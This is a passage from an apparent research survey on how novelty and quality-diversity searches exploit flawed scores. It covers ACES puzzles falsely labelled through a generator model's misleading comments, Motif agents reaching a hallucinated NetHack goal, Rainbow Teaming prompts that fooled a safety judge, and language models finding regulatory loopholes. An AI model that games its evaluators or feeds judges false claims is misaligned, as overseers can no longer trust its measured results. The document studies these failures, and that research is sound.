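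### Puzzles with false labels

A television really does produce new images, and silverware really does end up in new places. A search can also raise its novelty score by making old behaviour look new. This happened in ACES, a variant of MAP-Elites for collecting programming puzzles, which Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, built from language models. Its archive has a cell for each combination of 20 programming skills, such as recursion or geometry, with about 21,700 cells in all. The published version works as follows:

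1. ACES picks a target cell at random and takes one example puzzle from each of the three nearest cells that contain any.
2. A generator model reads the examples and writes new puzzles that should require the target skills.
3. A solver model attempts each puzzle 50 times. ACES discards any puzzle that it never solves and gives the others a higher score the more often it fails.
4. A labelling model decides which skills the puzzle requires, and ACES puts the puzzle in the matching cell.

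In preliminary experiments, the generator also wrote a description of each puzzle. Sometimes it wrote a simple, generic puzzle and listed the target skills in the description, although the puzzle didn't need them. The labelling model then labelled the puzzle with those skills, which gave it a rare combination. Puzzles with rare combinations served as examples more often, so the generator received more misleading descriptions and produced more of them.

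Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in an ablation study whose archive started with only three puzzles, compared with 155 in the published experiments. The generator put its claims in a comment above the code, the labelling model repeated them, and most of the archive's cells filled up. The archive therefore seemed to hold a wide variety of puzzles when it mostly held irrelevant code with false labels. The small starting archive may have made this easier, because with so few genuine puzzles to use as examples, one mislabelled puzzle could soon appear in a large share of the prompts.

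Falsely labeled puzzles didn't need high scores, because a label listing an unusual combination of skills was enough to fill an empty cell. A score-driven search would not have rewarded this exploit, because a simple puzzle gets a low difficulty score regardless of its label.

The fix stopped the generator's claims about a puzzle from influencing its label, though accounts of how it did so differ. According to Pourcel and colleagues, a model now describes each puzzle after the solver has solved it, without any mention of the target skills, and the labelling model reads that description together with the puzzle and a solution. Dharna and colleagues say the labelling model sees only the code.

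Ordinary labelling errors can also create false variety, even without any misleading claims. Pourcel and colleagues tagged 60 puzzles by hand and found that 71% of the tags the model assigned were right, and that the model found 75% of the correct tags. If the errors are independent, a puzzle given three tags has all three right only 36% of the time. If a labelling model scattered ten copies of the same puzzle at random over ten cells, the copies would fill between six and seven cells on average.

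Pourcel and colleagues therefore also measured variety with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the puzzles produced by several models. ACES hadn't used these embeddings in its search. Judged by the average distance between puzzles' embeddings, ACES still produced more variety than the rival methods, which is good evidence that its puzzles varied in more than their labels. One rival had used embeddings from one of these models to define its cells. It produced more variety when measured with that model's embeddings, but the gain didn't carry over well to embeddings from the other models. Measuring variety with a description that the search has never used can reveal when the search has only satisfied its own measure.

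### A minimum standard for novelty

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed adding minimal criteria to novelty search, so that a candidate's novelty counts only if the candidate is viable. In their maze without outer walls, for example, requiring robots to stop inside the maze would remove the reward for driving off into empty space. A criterion can also target randomness, since a robot that bounces around erratically will usually fail if it has to stop in roughly the same place in two trials.

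ACES uses a criterion of this kind, keeping only puzzles that the solver solves at least once in 50 attempts. This removes impossible puzzles, which would otherwise be an easy way to fill cells. It doesn't filter out false labels, since a simple puzzle with a false label passes easily.

The criterion itself can also be exploited. Pourcel and colleagues mention a puzzle that accepts each answer with a probability of 1 in 50, regardless of what it is. The chance that it accepts at least one of 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If it accepts exactly one, it gets a difficulty score of 98 out of 100 and beats nearly every genuine puzzle in its cell. The team didn't see this exploit in their experiments, but the criterion doesn't rule it out.

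A stricter criterion would block more exploits, but it could block the intermediate solutions that novelty search depends on. If a two-legged robot had to stay upright for the full 15 seconds before its novelty counted, none of the early robots would qualify, because they all fall over. Minimal criteria work best against failures that a designer can state as a rule and that evolution doesn't need to go through to reach a legitimate solution.

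### Language models as judges of interest

Zhang and colleagues tried to replace such rules with a language model's judgments of what people find interesting. Their method, OMNI, first weights each task by the agent's learning progress. A language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and labels each of the others as interesting or boring to learn. OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

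If the agent in the Crafter test makes equal progress on the 15 interesting tasks and the 90 repeats, and none on the difficult ones, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote 14% of the training to interesting tasks. OMNI would raise this to 99.4% if the model classified every task correctly. But if the model misclassifies one of the 15 as boring, the agent will hardly ever practise it, which could also make it harder to learn any tasks that depend on it.

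OMNI did better than both learning progress alone and random task selection in Crafter and two other simulated environments. This is evidence that a language model can help against trivial variation. The Crafter test was fairly easy for the judge, though, because the boring tasks were just numerical repeats. The agent also couldn't influence the judge, because it didn't write the task descriptions. In ACES, the generator wrote the descriptions, and the labelling model treated them as accurate.

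The judge's opinion is still a stand-in for what people find interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) measures how good a stand-in it is, using theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Gangloff recorded which theorems mathematicians had marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems, or named. A language model then rated each theorem from its statement.

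| Predictor | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Measurements of the statement and proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Both combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Each figure is the share of pairs in which the predictor ranked a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above one that they hadn't. Guessing would give 50%. The model did clearly better than chance, but slightly worse than a combination of simple measurements such as the length of the statement and the size of the proof. When it could also read the proof, it matched the measurements on main results and named theorems and beat them on the lists.

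Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on the lists to its knowledge of the theorems that people teach and survey. That knowledge should help least with new work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber have a similar doubt about OMNI, because what helps a person learn may not help an artificial system, and because current language models have no special insight into what they themselves could still learn.

An accuracy of 76% is also less useful when a search produces far more candidates than it keeps. Suppose a search generates 10,000 theorems, of which 100 are interesting, and keeps the 100 that the judge rates highest. If the ratings of interesting and uninteresting theorems follow bell curves of equal width, only about nine of the 100 it keeps will be interesting. This assumes the search samples theorems without learning what the judge rates highly. A search that optimised against the judge would probably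 do worse, but Gangloff's study didn't include one.

Something similar happened in Rainbow Teaming, which Dharna and colleagues also describe. Researchers used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored each prompt by how likely the answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that they confused both models. The second model rated safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

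A judging model therefore replaces one proxy with another. The new proxy can recognise that collecting nine pieces of wood is much like collecting eight, which a simple count can't. It also brings new loopholes, such as persuasive comments and inputs unlike anything in its training data. A language model also guided the NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal. Rainbow Teaming switched to a judge that compares answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately, which proved harder to fool.

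## Whether exploration finds exploits that score-driven search misses

Novelty and curiosity rewards have their own loopholes, but they may also lead a search to loopholes in the task's score that selection by score would never reach. Results from the relabelled hard maze suggest this, since novelty search reached the circle around the goal far more often than score-driven search did. Evidence about real exploits is harder to interpret because few experiments compare the exploits that each kind of search finds.

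### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between exploration and score-driven search gives both the same number of evaluations. Otherwise, one may find more exploits only because it tested more candidates. Equal numbers of iterations don't guarantee equal numbers of evaluations. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three program-search systems 100 iterations each. Of these, GEPA makes six to eleven evaluations per iteration, some on only part of the test data, while OpenEvolve makes one full evaluation.

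Comparing the two searches also requires testing them on the same loophole, which both must be able to use. Planting loopholes helps because researchers then know what there is to find.

Researchers also need to count variety, incidence and prevalence separately. An exploratory search adds variety when it finds an exploit that the score-driven search never reaches. If both find the same exploit, they may still differ in incidence (how many runs find it) or prevalence (how much of the population uses it). The counts should cover every candidate tested, because a score-driven search may find an exploit early and abandon it for something that scores higher. A record of final results would omit that exploit.

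Finally, the comparison needs enough runs. Suppose the exploratory search finds an exploit in two of three runs and the score-driven search in none of three. If the kind of search made no difference, there would still be a 20% chance that both successes fell on the exploratory side. With five successes in ten runs against none in ten, the chance of all five falling on that side would be 1.6%.

The audit of 600 program searches doesn't meet these conditions because its methods differed in several ways at once. The cache-policy searches don't meet them either, because they had one run per setting.

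### Motif and the hallucinated Oracle

Motif is the method behind the NetHack agents that hallucinated their goal. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built it around the short messages the game displays, such as "The door opens." It works in three steps:

1. Llama 2, a language model, compares 500,000 pairs of messages and picks the one in each pair that suggests better progress.
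2. A second neural network learns from these choices to give every message a reward.
3. Agents learn by reinforcement learning to collect this reward as well as the task's own reward for finding the Oracle.

Motif divides a message's reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so the reward for a second appearance is an eighth of the reward for the first. It therefore rewards variety as well as progress.

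The exploit is hard to carry out. The agent has to survive for thousands of turns until it meets and kills a yellow mold, the monster that causes the hallucinations. It must then eat the mold, find another monster and avoid attacking it until the Oracle appears in its place. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues give 40%.

Motif found this exploit, but agents trained only on the task's reward didn't. Klissarov and colleagues also tried three established curiosity rewards (RND, E3B and NovelD), and none made meaningful progress on the task. Motif's success rate is an average over ten training runs, so it doesn't show how many of those runs found the exploit. It could mean that all ten agents succeeded in 30% of their games, or that three succeeded nearly always and seven never did.

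The comparison with earlier work by other teams is weaker. Klissarov and colleagues changed the game so that agents could eat any item they carried, which the standard version mostly prevents. They don't say whether the exploit depended on this change, so agents trained on the standard version may not have had the same loophole. Motif's messages also came from ten earlier training runs of a billion steps each, an advantage that equal training time wouldn't remove.

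### Deeper exploration or better play

Klissarov and colleagues suspected that stronger exploration led Motif's agents to the exploit, but the agents may have found it because they played better. The exploit required waiting thousands of turns for a yellow mold, which an agent that dies early can't do. In the experiments on the ordinary game score, agents trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the score itself.

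Another test removed the language model from Motif by giving every message the same reward. If the discount for repeats stayed in place, these agents earned reward only for seeing a variety of messages. They made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task, so rewarding novelty wasn't enough without the language model's preferences. The model's size also mattered. Agents found an Oracle much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions.

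Those preferences also favoured parts of the exploit. The messages with the highest rewards include several about killing monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat. An agent that seeks out such messages will probably kill and eat many monsters, and one of them may eventually be a yellow mold. This would explain the result without any general improvement in exploration, but it is an inference, because Klissarov and colleagues didn't test which messages led to the exploit.

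When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, Motif's agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. In another test, they changed the task so that a hallucinated Oracle didn't count, and Motif still succeeded, though less often. The same method could reach either the exploit or the intended solution, depending on the details of its reward. This is better evidence that changing a search changes how it exploits a task than that a stronger search exploits tasks more.

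### Coverage and bugs in game testing

*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines evolution with reinforcement learning to test games, training agents that balance winning a game against exploring it. The agents found three previously unknown bugs in two commercial games, and the developers confirmed them. This doesn't show that agents trained only to win would have missed the bugs.

Other researchers measure coverage, the share of a game that the agents visit. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents on a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, lifts and some planted bugs. The reward for reaching a place was

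0.5 × (1 − visits/500)

so a new place earned 0.5, and a place with 500 visits earned nothing. The agents covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours, while agents that acted randomly reached only the easily accessible areas. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that several curious agents working together achieved higher coverage than one. Neither comparison involves a score-driven search, and coverage is only a stand-in for the number of bugs.

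*CCPT* (Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two can diverge. Its agents had to reach four goal areas on a similar map with planted bugs. Some agents earned a curiosity reward, some an imitation reward for moving like a human expert, and others a mixture. The paper's own method varied the proportions of the mixture at random from one trial to the next. The software also flagged suspicious routes for the designers.

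| Reward | States visited | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and imitation, varying mixture | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity and imitation, fixed equal mixture | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |

Agents with only the curiosity reward visited 25% more states than agents with the varying mixture but found three fewer bugs. One possible reason is that the bugs most useful for reaching a goal lie near the normal route to it, where the imitation reward kept the agents. For example, one agent learned to use a glitch that let it jump repeatedly in mid-air to get over a wall around a goal.

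This experiment is close to a fair test of variety, since every method faced the same planted bugs and the researchers searched the whole training record, including routes the agents later abandoned. But it only compares exploration methods with each other, because no group was trained on the goal reward alone. That reward was so rare that such agents would hardly ever have received it. The results also include only one total per method, so the difference between 13 bugs and 10 could be chance.

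### Fuzzing as novelty search

Coverage-guided fuzzing is a form of novelty search applied to ordinary software. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it crash or misbehave. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program's code run on each input, and this record serves as the behaviour characterization. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer stores it in an archive, and it makes new inputs by mutating the stored ones.

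To see when this helps, suppose a program crashes only if an input starts with four particular bytes, which the program checks one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. A search that scores inputs only by whether they cause a crash does no better, because every input before the first crash gets the same score.

A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the four bytes one by one. Each correct byte makes the program run more code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer picks a stored input at random each time and gives one of the four bytes a random value, it needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the program instead compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct input reaches no new code, so the fuzzer loses this advantage.

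Exploration should therefore help most with exploits whose intermediate steps count as novel but don't raise the score. The Oracle exploit seems to fit, since killing and eating the mold earns no reward from the task itself. But the curiosity rewards failed, which shows that seeking novelty doesn't always lead to the missing steps.

### Twenty hockey agents and two strategies

When the score gives plenty of guidance, a search may instead keep returning the same few exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacking player to score goals against the game's computer-controlled goalie, using the same actions a human player has.

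They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times from different random starting points. Eleven agents ended with a backhand shot from the right of the goal, and nine with a snapshot from the left. Their own method, RAID, trains agents one after another:

1. Train an agent until it scores in 90% of attempts or stops improving.
2. Record the average position and the most common type of shot over 100 of its goals.
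3. Train the next agent with no reward for goals that use the same type of shot within two metres of that position, or of any other position on record.

With ten agents, RAID found both of the strategies that the ordinary agents ended with, and eight others. In a first presentation to the game's developers, six of RAID's strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Fuchs and colleagues kept secret which six, but the ordinary agents' two strategies could have included at most two of them, if the goalie was the same in both experiments.

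This is good evidence that RAID produces more variety, especially since ordinary learning had twice as many training runs. If at least 14% of ordinary runs ended in some other strategy, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be less than 5%. The total training times may have differed, since an ordinary run took between 16 and 152 minutes and the ten RAID agents took 14 hours together.

The experiment doesn't show that RAID produces exploits more often than ordinary learning. Ordinary learning returned an exploit in about half of its runs if one of the two common strategies is an exploit, and in every run if both are. The comparison also covers only agents' final strategies. An ordinary agent may have scored in several other ways during training before settling on the most reliable one.

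The count of eight extra strategies depends partly on the two-metre rule, because a wider circle would merge some of them. One agent shot from either of two positions, and about a third of its shots fell outside the recorded circle, so a later agent could still earn reward for those shots. Some agents learned to score without shooting, which the software at first didn't record as a strategy. The six matches are more convincing than the count of eight, since human testers had identified those exploits without using the rule.

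RAID found fewer new strategies as it continued. In a run of 30 agents, 19 scored in at least 10% of their attempts, the minimum for recording a strategy, but only three of the last 11 did. Every agent was still rewarded for scoring, so RAID resembles quality-diversity search more than pure novelty search.

### Edit size and correctness checks in program search

When a language model writes the candidates, the size of its edits is another exploration setting. Small edits are enough for some exploits, such as the cache-policy one, which required removing only five characters. A model that rewrites a whole file at once can change several parts together. It could reach exploits whose parts bring no benefit separately, like those behind a fitness valley, and it has more opportunities to leave out something the evaluator doesn't check. Rewriting the whole file could also help it reach a complicated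 honest solution.

Other differences between systems can make the effect of exploration hard to isolate. Of the systems that Cheng and colleagues compared, ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that pass a correctness check, while OpenEvolve has no such check. If OpenEvolve produced more exploits, the missing check alone could explain the difference.

### An evolutionary search for legal loopholes

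In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested evolution and reinforcement learning on finding loopholes in rules. They created 72 simulated settings, each with a set of rules and a score. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations without their later amendments, and the missing amendments show which loopholes a search could find. In the airline setting, for example, a traveller scores points for reaching a city cheaply, and can exploit the rules by booking a cheaper ticket to a farther destination with a layover in that city, then skipping the last flight.

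A language model writes plans, and a simulator scores them. Under reinforcement learning, a plan that breaks a rule gets no points. Any other plan gets 0.5 points, or 1 point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more point for its rank in its batch. After each round, the system adds a rule against every loophole the model used successfully, so the search has to find something else, as in RAID.

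Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that don't train the model. The first samples plans independently, the second prompts the model again with the new rules after each round, and the third, an evolutionary search called EvoPrompt, combines and mutates earlier plans. Each method could produce the same number of plans. The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found. The fictional settings have the same loopholes as the invented ones but take place in imaginary worlds.

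| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning was clearly ahead only on the real regulations. Evolution found more loopholes than independent sampling in the invented regulations, but it had no advantage on the real regulations or in the fictional worlds.

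These averages don't show whether a method finds new exploits or more of the same ones. If evolution finds 53% of the loopholes and reinforcement learning finds 61%, reinforcement learning could find every loophole that evolution does, or each method could find many that the other misses. The evolutionary search also selects plans by score, so its results don't show what rewarding novelty would do.

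The share of loopholes found isn't a perfect measure of variety either, because one plan can use several. In the airline setting, a single plan from reinforcement learning matched nine of the ten known loopholes. Across the real regulations, reinforcement learning's first plan covered an average of 44% of the known loopholes and evolution's covered 43%, but reinforcement learning's later plans added more than evolution's did.

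The plans from evolutionary search also seem to have been less varied than they looked. When Liu and colleagues put the plans through repeated rounds of new rules, many of the apparently independent plans from evolution failed quickly, while those from reinforcement learning survived longer. A language model rated evolution's plans as more severe but less feasible, and Liu and colleagues think this is because the plans relied on invented details about institutions. Some of them may therefore not be exploits.

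When Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, most settings reached their best scores early, but the number of loopholes continued to rise. Many later plans used an old loophole in a form that complied with the wording of the new rules, so variety probably increased less than the count did.

Liu and colleagues also varied the diversity of the model's plans within a single method, reinforcement learning. In three high-stakes settings, it normally found 70% of the known loopholes. When they lowered the model's temperature to 0.3, which makes its plans less varied, it found 57%. This comparison isolates the effect of exploration better than the one between methods, and it suggests that less exploration leads to fewer kinds of exploit. The effect was modest, and three settings are too few to show how general it is.

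## Diversity and the extreme values of a flawed score

Two searches can test the same candidates and still return different numbers of exploits if they differ in how many candidates compete for each place in the result. In a score-driven search, every candidate competes with every other, whereas in a quality-diversity algorithm, candidates in different niches don't compete directly, as *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* notes. A simple statistical model shows how much this matters when the score is flawed.

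### The score as goal plus error

The model splits a candidate's score M into two parts:

M = G + ξ

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a candidate's score as G + ξ, where G is how well the candidate does on the real goal and ξ is the error. They use this model to work out when maximising a measure stops helping. A candidate can get a high score through a high G, a large ξ or both, so a search that picks the highest score also selects for error. For the same reason, the student with the top mark in a large exam is probably both good and lucky.

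Suppose that the true quality G and the error ξ are independent, and that each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 10,000 random candidates lies on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 5.4. Because G and ξ have equal variance, each contributes half of that on average, or 2.7. If ξ had only a ninth of G's variance, it would contribute on average a tenth of the winner's score.

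If the same 10,000 candidates are divided equally among 100 cells that are unrelated to quality, each elite is the best of 100 candidates. The elites' scores average 3.5, of which 1.8 is error. Their average error is a third smaller than the single winner's, but so is their average true quality.

The archive also contains the overall winner, because the highest-scoring of all 10,000 candidates must also have the highest score in its cell. A designer who runs MAP-Elites and then picks the highest-scoring elite gets the same candidate, with the same error of 2.7.

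### Adding a rare exploit

A loophole usually has no effect on most candidates' scores and a huge effect on a few, so the errors it causes don't follow a bell curve. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that beats every honest score but has a true quality of 0, the same as an average random candidate. By the sampling formula for rare exploits, 10,000 candidates have a 99.995% chance of including at least one, so the single-winner search almost certainly returns an exploit. If the exploit can occur in any cell, each of the 100 cells has a 9.5% chance of containing one, and about 9.5 of the 100 elites are exploits on average.

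The table varies the number of cells and keeps the total at 10,000 candidates.

| Cells | Candidates per cell | Average error of an honest elite | Elites that are exploits | Average true quality of all elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 (100%) | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 6.3 (63%) | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.8 | 9.5 (9.5%) | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 | 10 (1%) | 1.1 |

An archive with more cells contains more exploits, but they make up a smaller share of its elites. Most elites are exploits when there are 10 cells. With 1,000 cells, nearly all are legitimate solutions, but each is only the best of ten candidates and isn't very good. Of these four settings, 100 cells produces the best elites on average.

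For a fixed number of cells in this model, this protection weakens as the search evaluates more candidates. With 100 cells, 63 elites are exploits after 100,000 candidates, and 95 are after 300,000.

If the exploit instead requires a behaviour that belongs to one cell, at most one of the 100 cells can have an exploit as its elite, however long the search runs. The single-winner search still returns the exploit.

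### Inheritance between cells

These figures assume independent candidates, but MAP-Elites creates candidates by mutating elites. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) describe each child as a near replica of a candidate already in the grid. Mutating elites made a large difference in Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot experiment. MAP-Elites filled 10,670 cells in one million evaluations, about 2,000 more than random sampling filled in 20 million.

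Exploits can spread by the same route. Suppose that 100 cells start with honest elites and that each step creates one child from a randomly chosen elite. As before, 1 child in 1,000 is a newly discovered exploit. In addition, a child of an exploit has a probability q of inheriting the exploit and landing in a random cell. If exploits hold a share x of the cells, their number grows on average by

(1 − x) × (0.001 + q × x)

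per step. The factor 1 − x appears because a child that lands in a cell already held by an exploit adds nothing to the count.

With q = 0, about 9.5 cells hold exploits after 10,000 steps, as in the independent case. With q = 1%, about 15 do, and with q = 10%, nearly all do. Exploits are then more likely to be parents as they become more common, and the same feedback drives takeover in an ordinary population.

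Inheritance also makes runs differ more from one another. With q = 10%, 14% of runs still have no exploit after 2,000 steps, whereas a run that found one almost immediately has about seven cells holding it or its descendants. A designer who inspects only one archive could therefore be misled about how often the problem occurs.

In a real archive, children tend to fall in cells near their parents, which slows a loophole's spread. A loophole that depends on certain behaviours also can't spread beyond the cells for those behaviours, as in the earlier example of walking robots.

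### When errors have heavy tails

In the normal model, the single winner was truly better than the average elite, but in the rare-exploit model it was worse. The results differ because of the tail of the error distribution, which determines how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. It falls extremely fast under a normal distribution, whereas under a power law, doubling the size of a large error divides its probability by a fixed number, so enormous errors remain possible.

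El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens to true quality when only candidates scoring above a rising threshold are kept. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. Their results depend on the distributions of true quality and of the discrepancy between quality and score.

| True quality | Error | Effect of keeping only the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
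| Normal | Normal | Score and quality stay positively correlated, but less and less |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to that of an average candidate |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |
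| No lower limit | Tail thickest for the worst candidates | Quality can fall without limit |

The power-law result in the third row is surprising because error is independent of quality there. It arises because the larger the error a candidate needs to reach a given score, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average. With the decay rate that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots, errors of at least x average 1.67x. Candidates with a true quality of 0 need an error of at least 10 to reach a score of 10, and those that reach it score 16.7 on average. Candidates with a true quality of 1 need an error of only 9, and those that reach 10 score 16 on average. Among the candidates that reach 10, the worse ones therefore score higher on average.

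Under normal errors, adding candidates to an archive cell widens the gap between its elite's score and true quality, but it also improves the elite. Dividing the evaluation budget over many cells therefore lowers the elites' true quality somewhat. Under exponential errors, extra candidates eventually raise only the score, so the designer can use those evaluations on more cells without making the elites worse.

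If a score's errors follow a power law, a cell can receive too many candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half. Keeping only the best of 100 candidates in a cell would require a correlation of 0.99995, and keeping the best of 10,000 would require 0.999999995. Giving each cell fewer candidates lowers the requirement, but few real proxies would reach even 0.99995.

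The damage can also start only under extreme selection. In one of their plots, where quality and error both follow power laws, the correlation turns negative only around the top 1 in 4 million. Cells that receive a few thousand candidates each would stay far from that point, while a single-winner search with a large budget could reach it.

The last row of the table is the most dangerous case and the one where cells could help most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thicker for worse candidates. Selecting for the score then picks worse and worse candidates. If those candidates behave alike, MAP-Elites confines them to a few cells. But their scores will be the highest in the archive, so a designer who sorts the elites by score will find the worst ones at the top.

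### Where a diverse search looks

Tail statistics describe how many errors a search selects, but not where the honest alternatives are in the space of behaviours. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account that helps fill this gap. The paper represents each policy, or way of acting, by how often the policy takes each action in each state. All possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in which to move through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy from inside the shape raises both rewards at first. Once the search reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the true reward may then fall.

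In a small example, an agent divides its time between two tasks, A and B, and idles for the rest. The true reward is 1 for full-time work on A and 3 for full-time work on B, and the proxy swaps these values. The agent starts with 20% of its time on each task, for a true reward of 0.8. Following the proxy, it increases A three times as fast as B until it has no idle time left, with 65% on A, 35% on B and a true reward of 1.7. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving time from B to A, so it ends with all its time on A and a true reward of 1.

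Now give MAP-Elites five cells, defined by the share of time spent on A, and let it find the highest proxy score in each.

| Share of time on A | Proxy score of the elite | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 20–40% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 40–60% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 60–80% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 80–100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the five elites have a higher true reward than anything on the proxy's path, because the cells keep the search in places that the proxy leads away from. But the proxy scores rank the elites in exactly the reverse order of their true reward. The choice of cells also matters. If the designer had described behaviour by idle time, the best-scoring agent in every cell would have worked only on A, and no elite would have had a true reward above 1.

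Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The effect is therefore not rare in such environments, but the figure doesn't measure how often real proxies cause it. They also prove that stopping early prevents the drop if the designer knows a limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. In their tests, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. An archive needs no such limit, but the designer has to work out which elite to trust.

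### Lucky elites

In all these examples, the error in a candidate's score is fixed, so a second test would give the same score. Noisy tests add an error that changes each time. For example, a robot might start in a slightly different position, or a sensor might misread its speed.

MAP-Elites handles noisy scores badly because an elite keeps a lucky score until another candidate beats it. *Extract-QD Framework* describes how the error grows, since only a luckier candidate can replace a lucky one. If all the candidates in a cell are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the elite's score is too high by 2.5 on average after 100 candidates and by 3.9 after 10,000. An elite's children can inherit an exploit but not luck, because each child is tested separately. Lucky elites still become common in an archive because every cell keeps its highest-scoring candidate.

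*Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk only 1% of the time. MAP-Elites tests the controller once and keeps it if the robot happens to walk. If a search tests 300 such controllers once each, there is a 95% chance that at least one will make the robot walk.

Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. If a sensor records that a robot walks on three legs when it uses four, the robot may replace a slower one that really walks on three. Researchers therefore retest every elite many times, move each to the cell where it belongs, and keep the best in each cell. *Extract-QD Framework* calls the original archive "illusory" and the result "corrected".

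Flageat and Cully tested MAP-Elites on a mathematical test function, a simulated arm with eight joints and a six-legged robot, adding random noise to both the score and the behaviour description. Fewer than 20% of the elites were in the right cell. The grids had about 10,000 cells, so even a small error could move a candidate into a neighbouring cell. A coarser grid would probably have had fewer misplaced elites.

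### Retesting and its cost

The simplest remedy is to test each candidate several times and use the average. Averaging N tests divides the standard deviation of the noise by √N, but a fixed budget then covers only 1/N as many candidates. The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 evaluations per cell, now assuming that all of the error comes from noise.

| Tests per candidate | Candidates per cell | True quality of the elite | Error in its score |
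|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Testing each candidate up to about four times makes the scores much more accurate with almost no loss in quality. With ten tests each, the elites are noticeably worse.

Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, proposed spending the tests where they matter. In outline, their method works as follows:

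1. Test a new candidate once and find its cell. If the cell is empty, keep the candidate.
2. If it scores below the elite's average, discard it and test the elite once more.
3. Otherwise, keep testing it until it has had as many tests as the elite, and replace the elite only if its average is still higher.
4. If new tests show that an elite belongs in another cell, move it there and promote the next best candidate in the old cell.

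On a test function with noisy scores, this method produced higher total quality after correction than testing every candidate 1, 10 or 100 times. When the behaviour description was noisy too, the archives of the three simpler methods got worse as the search continued. On a simulated two-legged robot, ten tests per candidate worked best and the new method came second. The ranking is uncertain because there were only three runs for each version of the test function and one for the robot.

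Moving the elites was essential. Flageat and Cully tried a version that retested elites but left them in place, and it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Good candidates stayed in the wrong cells, and their accurate scores made them hard to replace.

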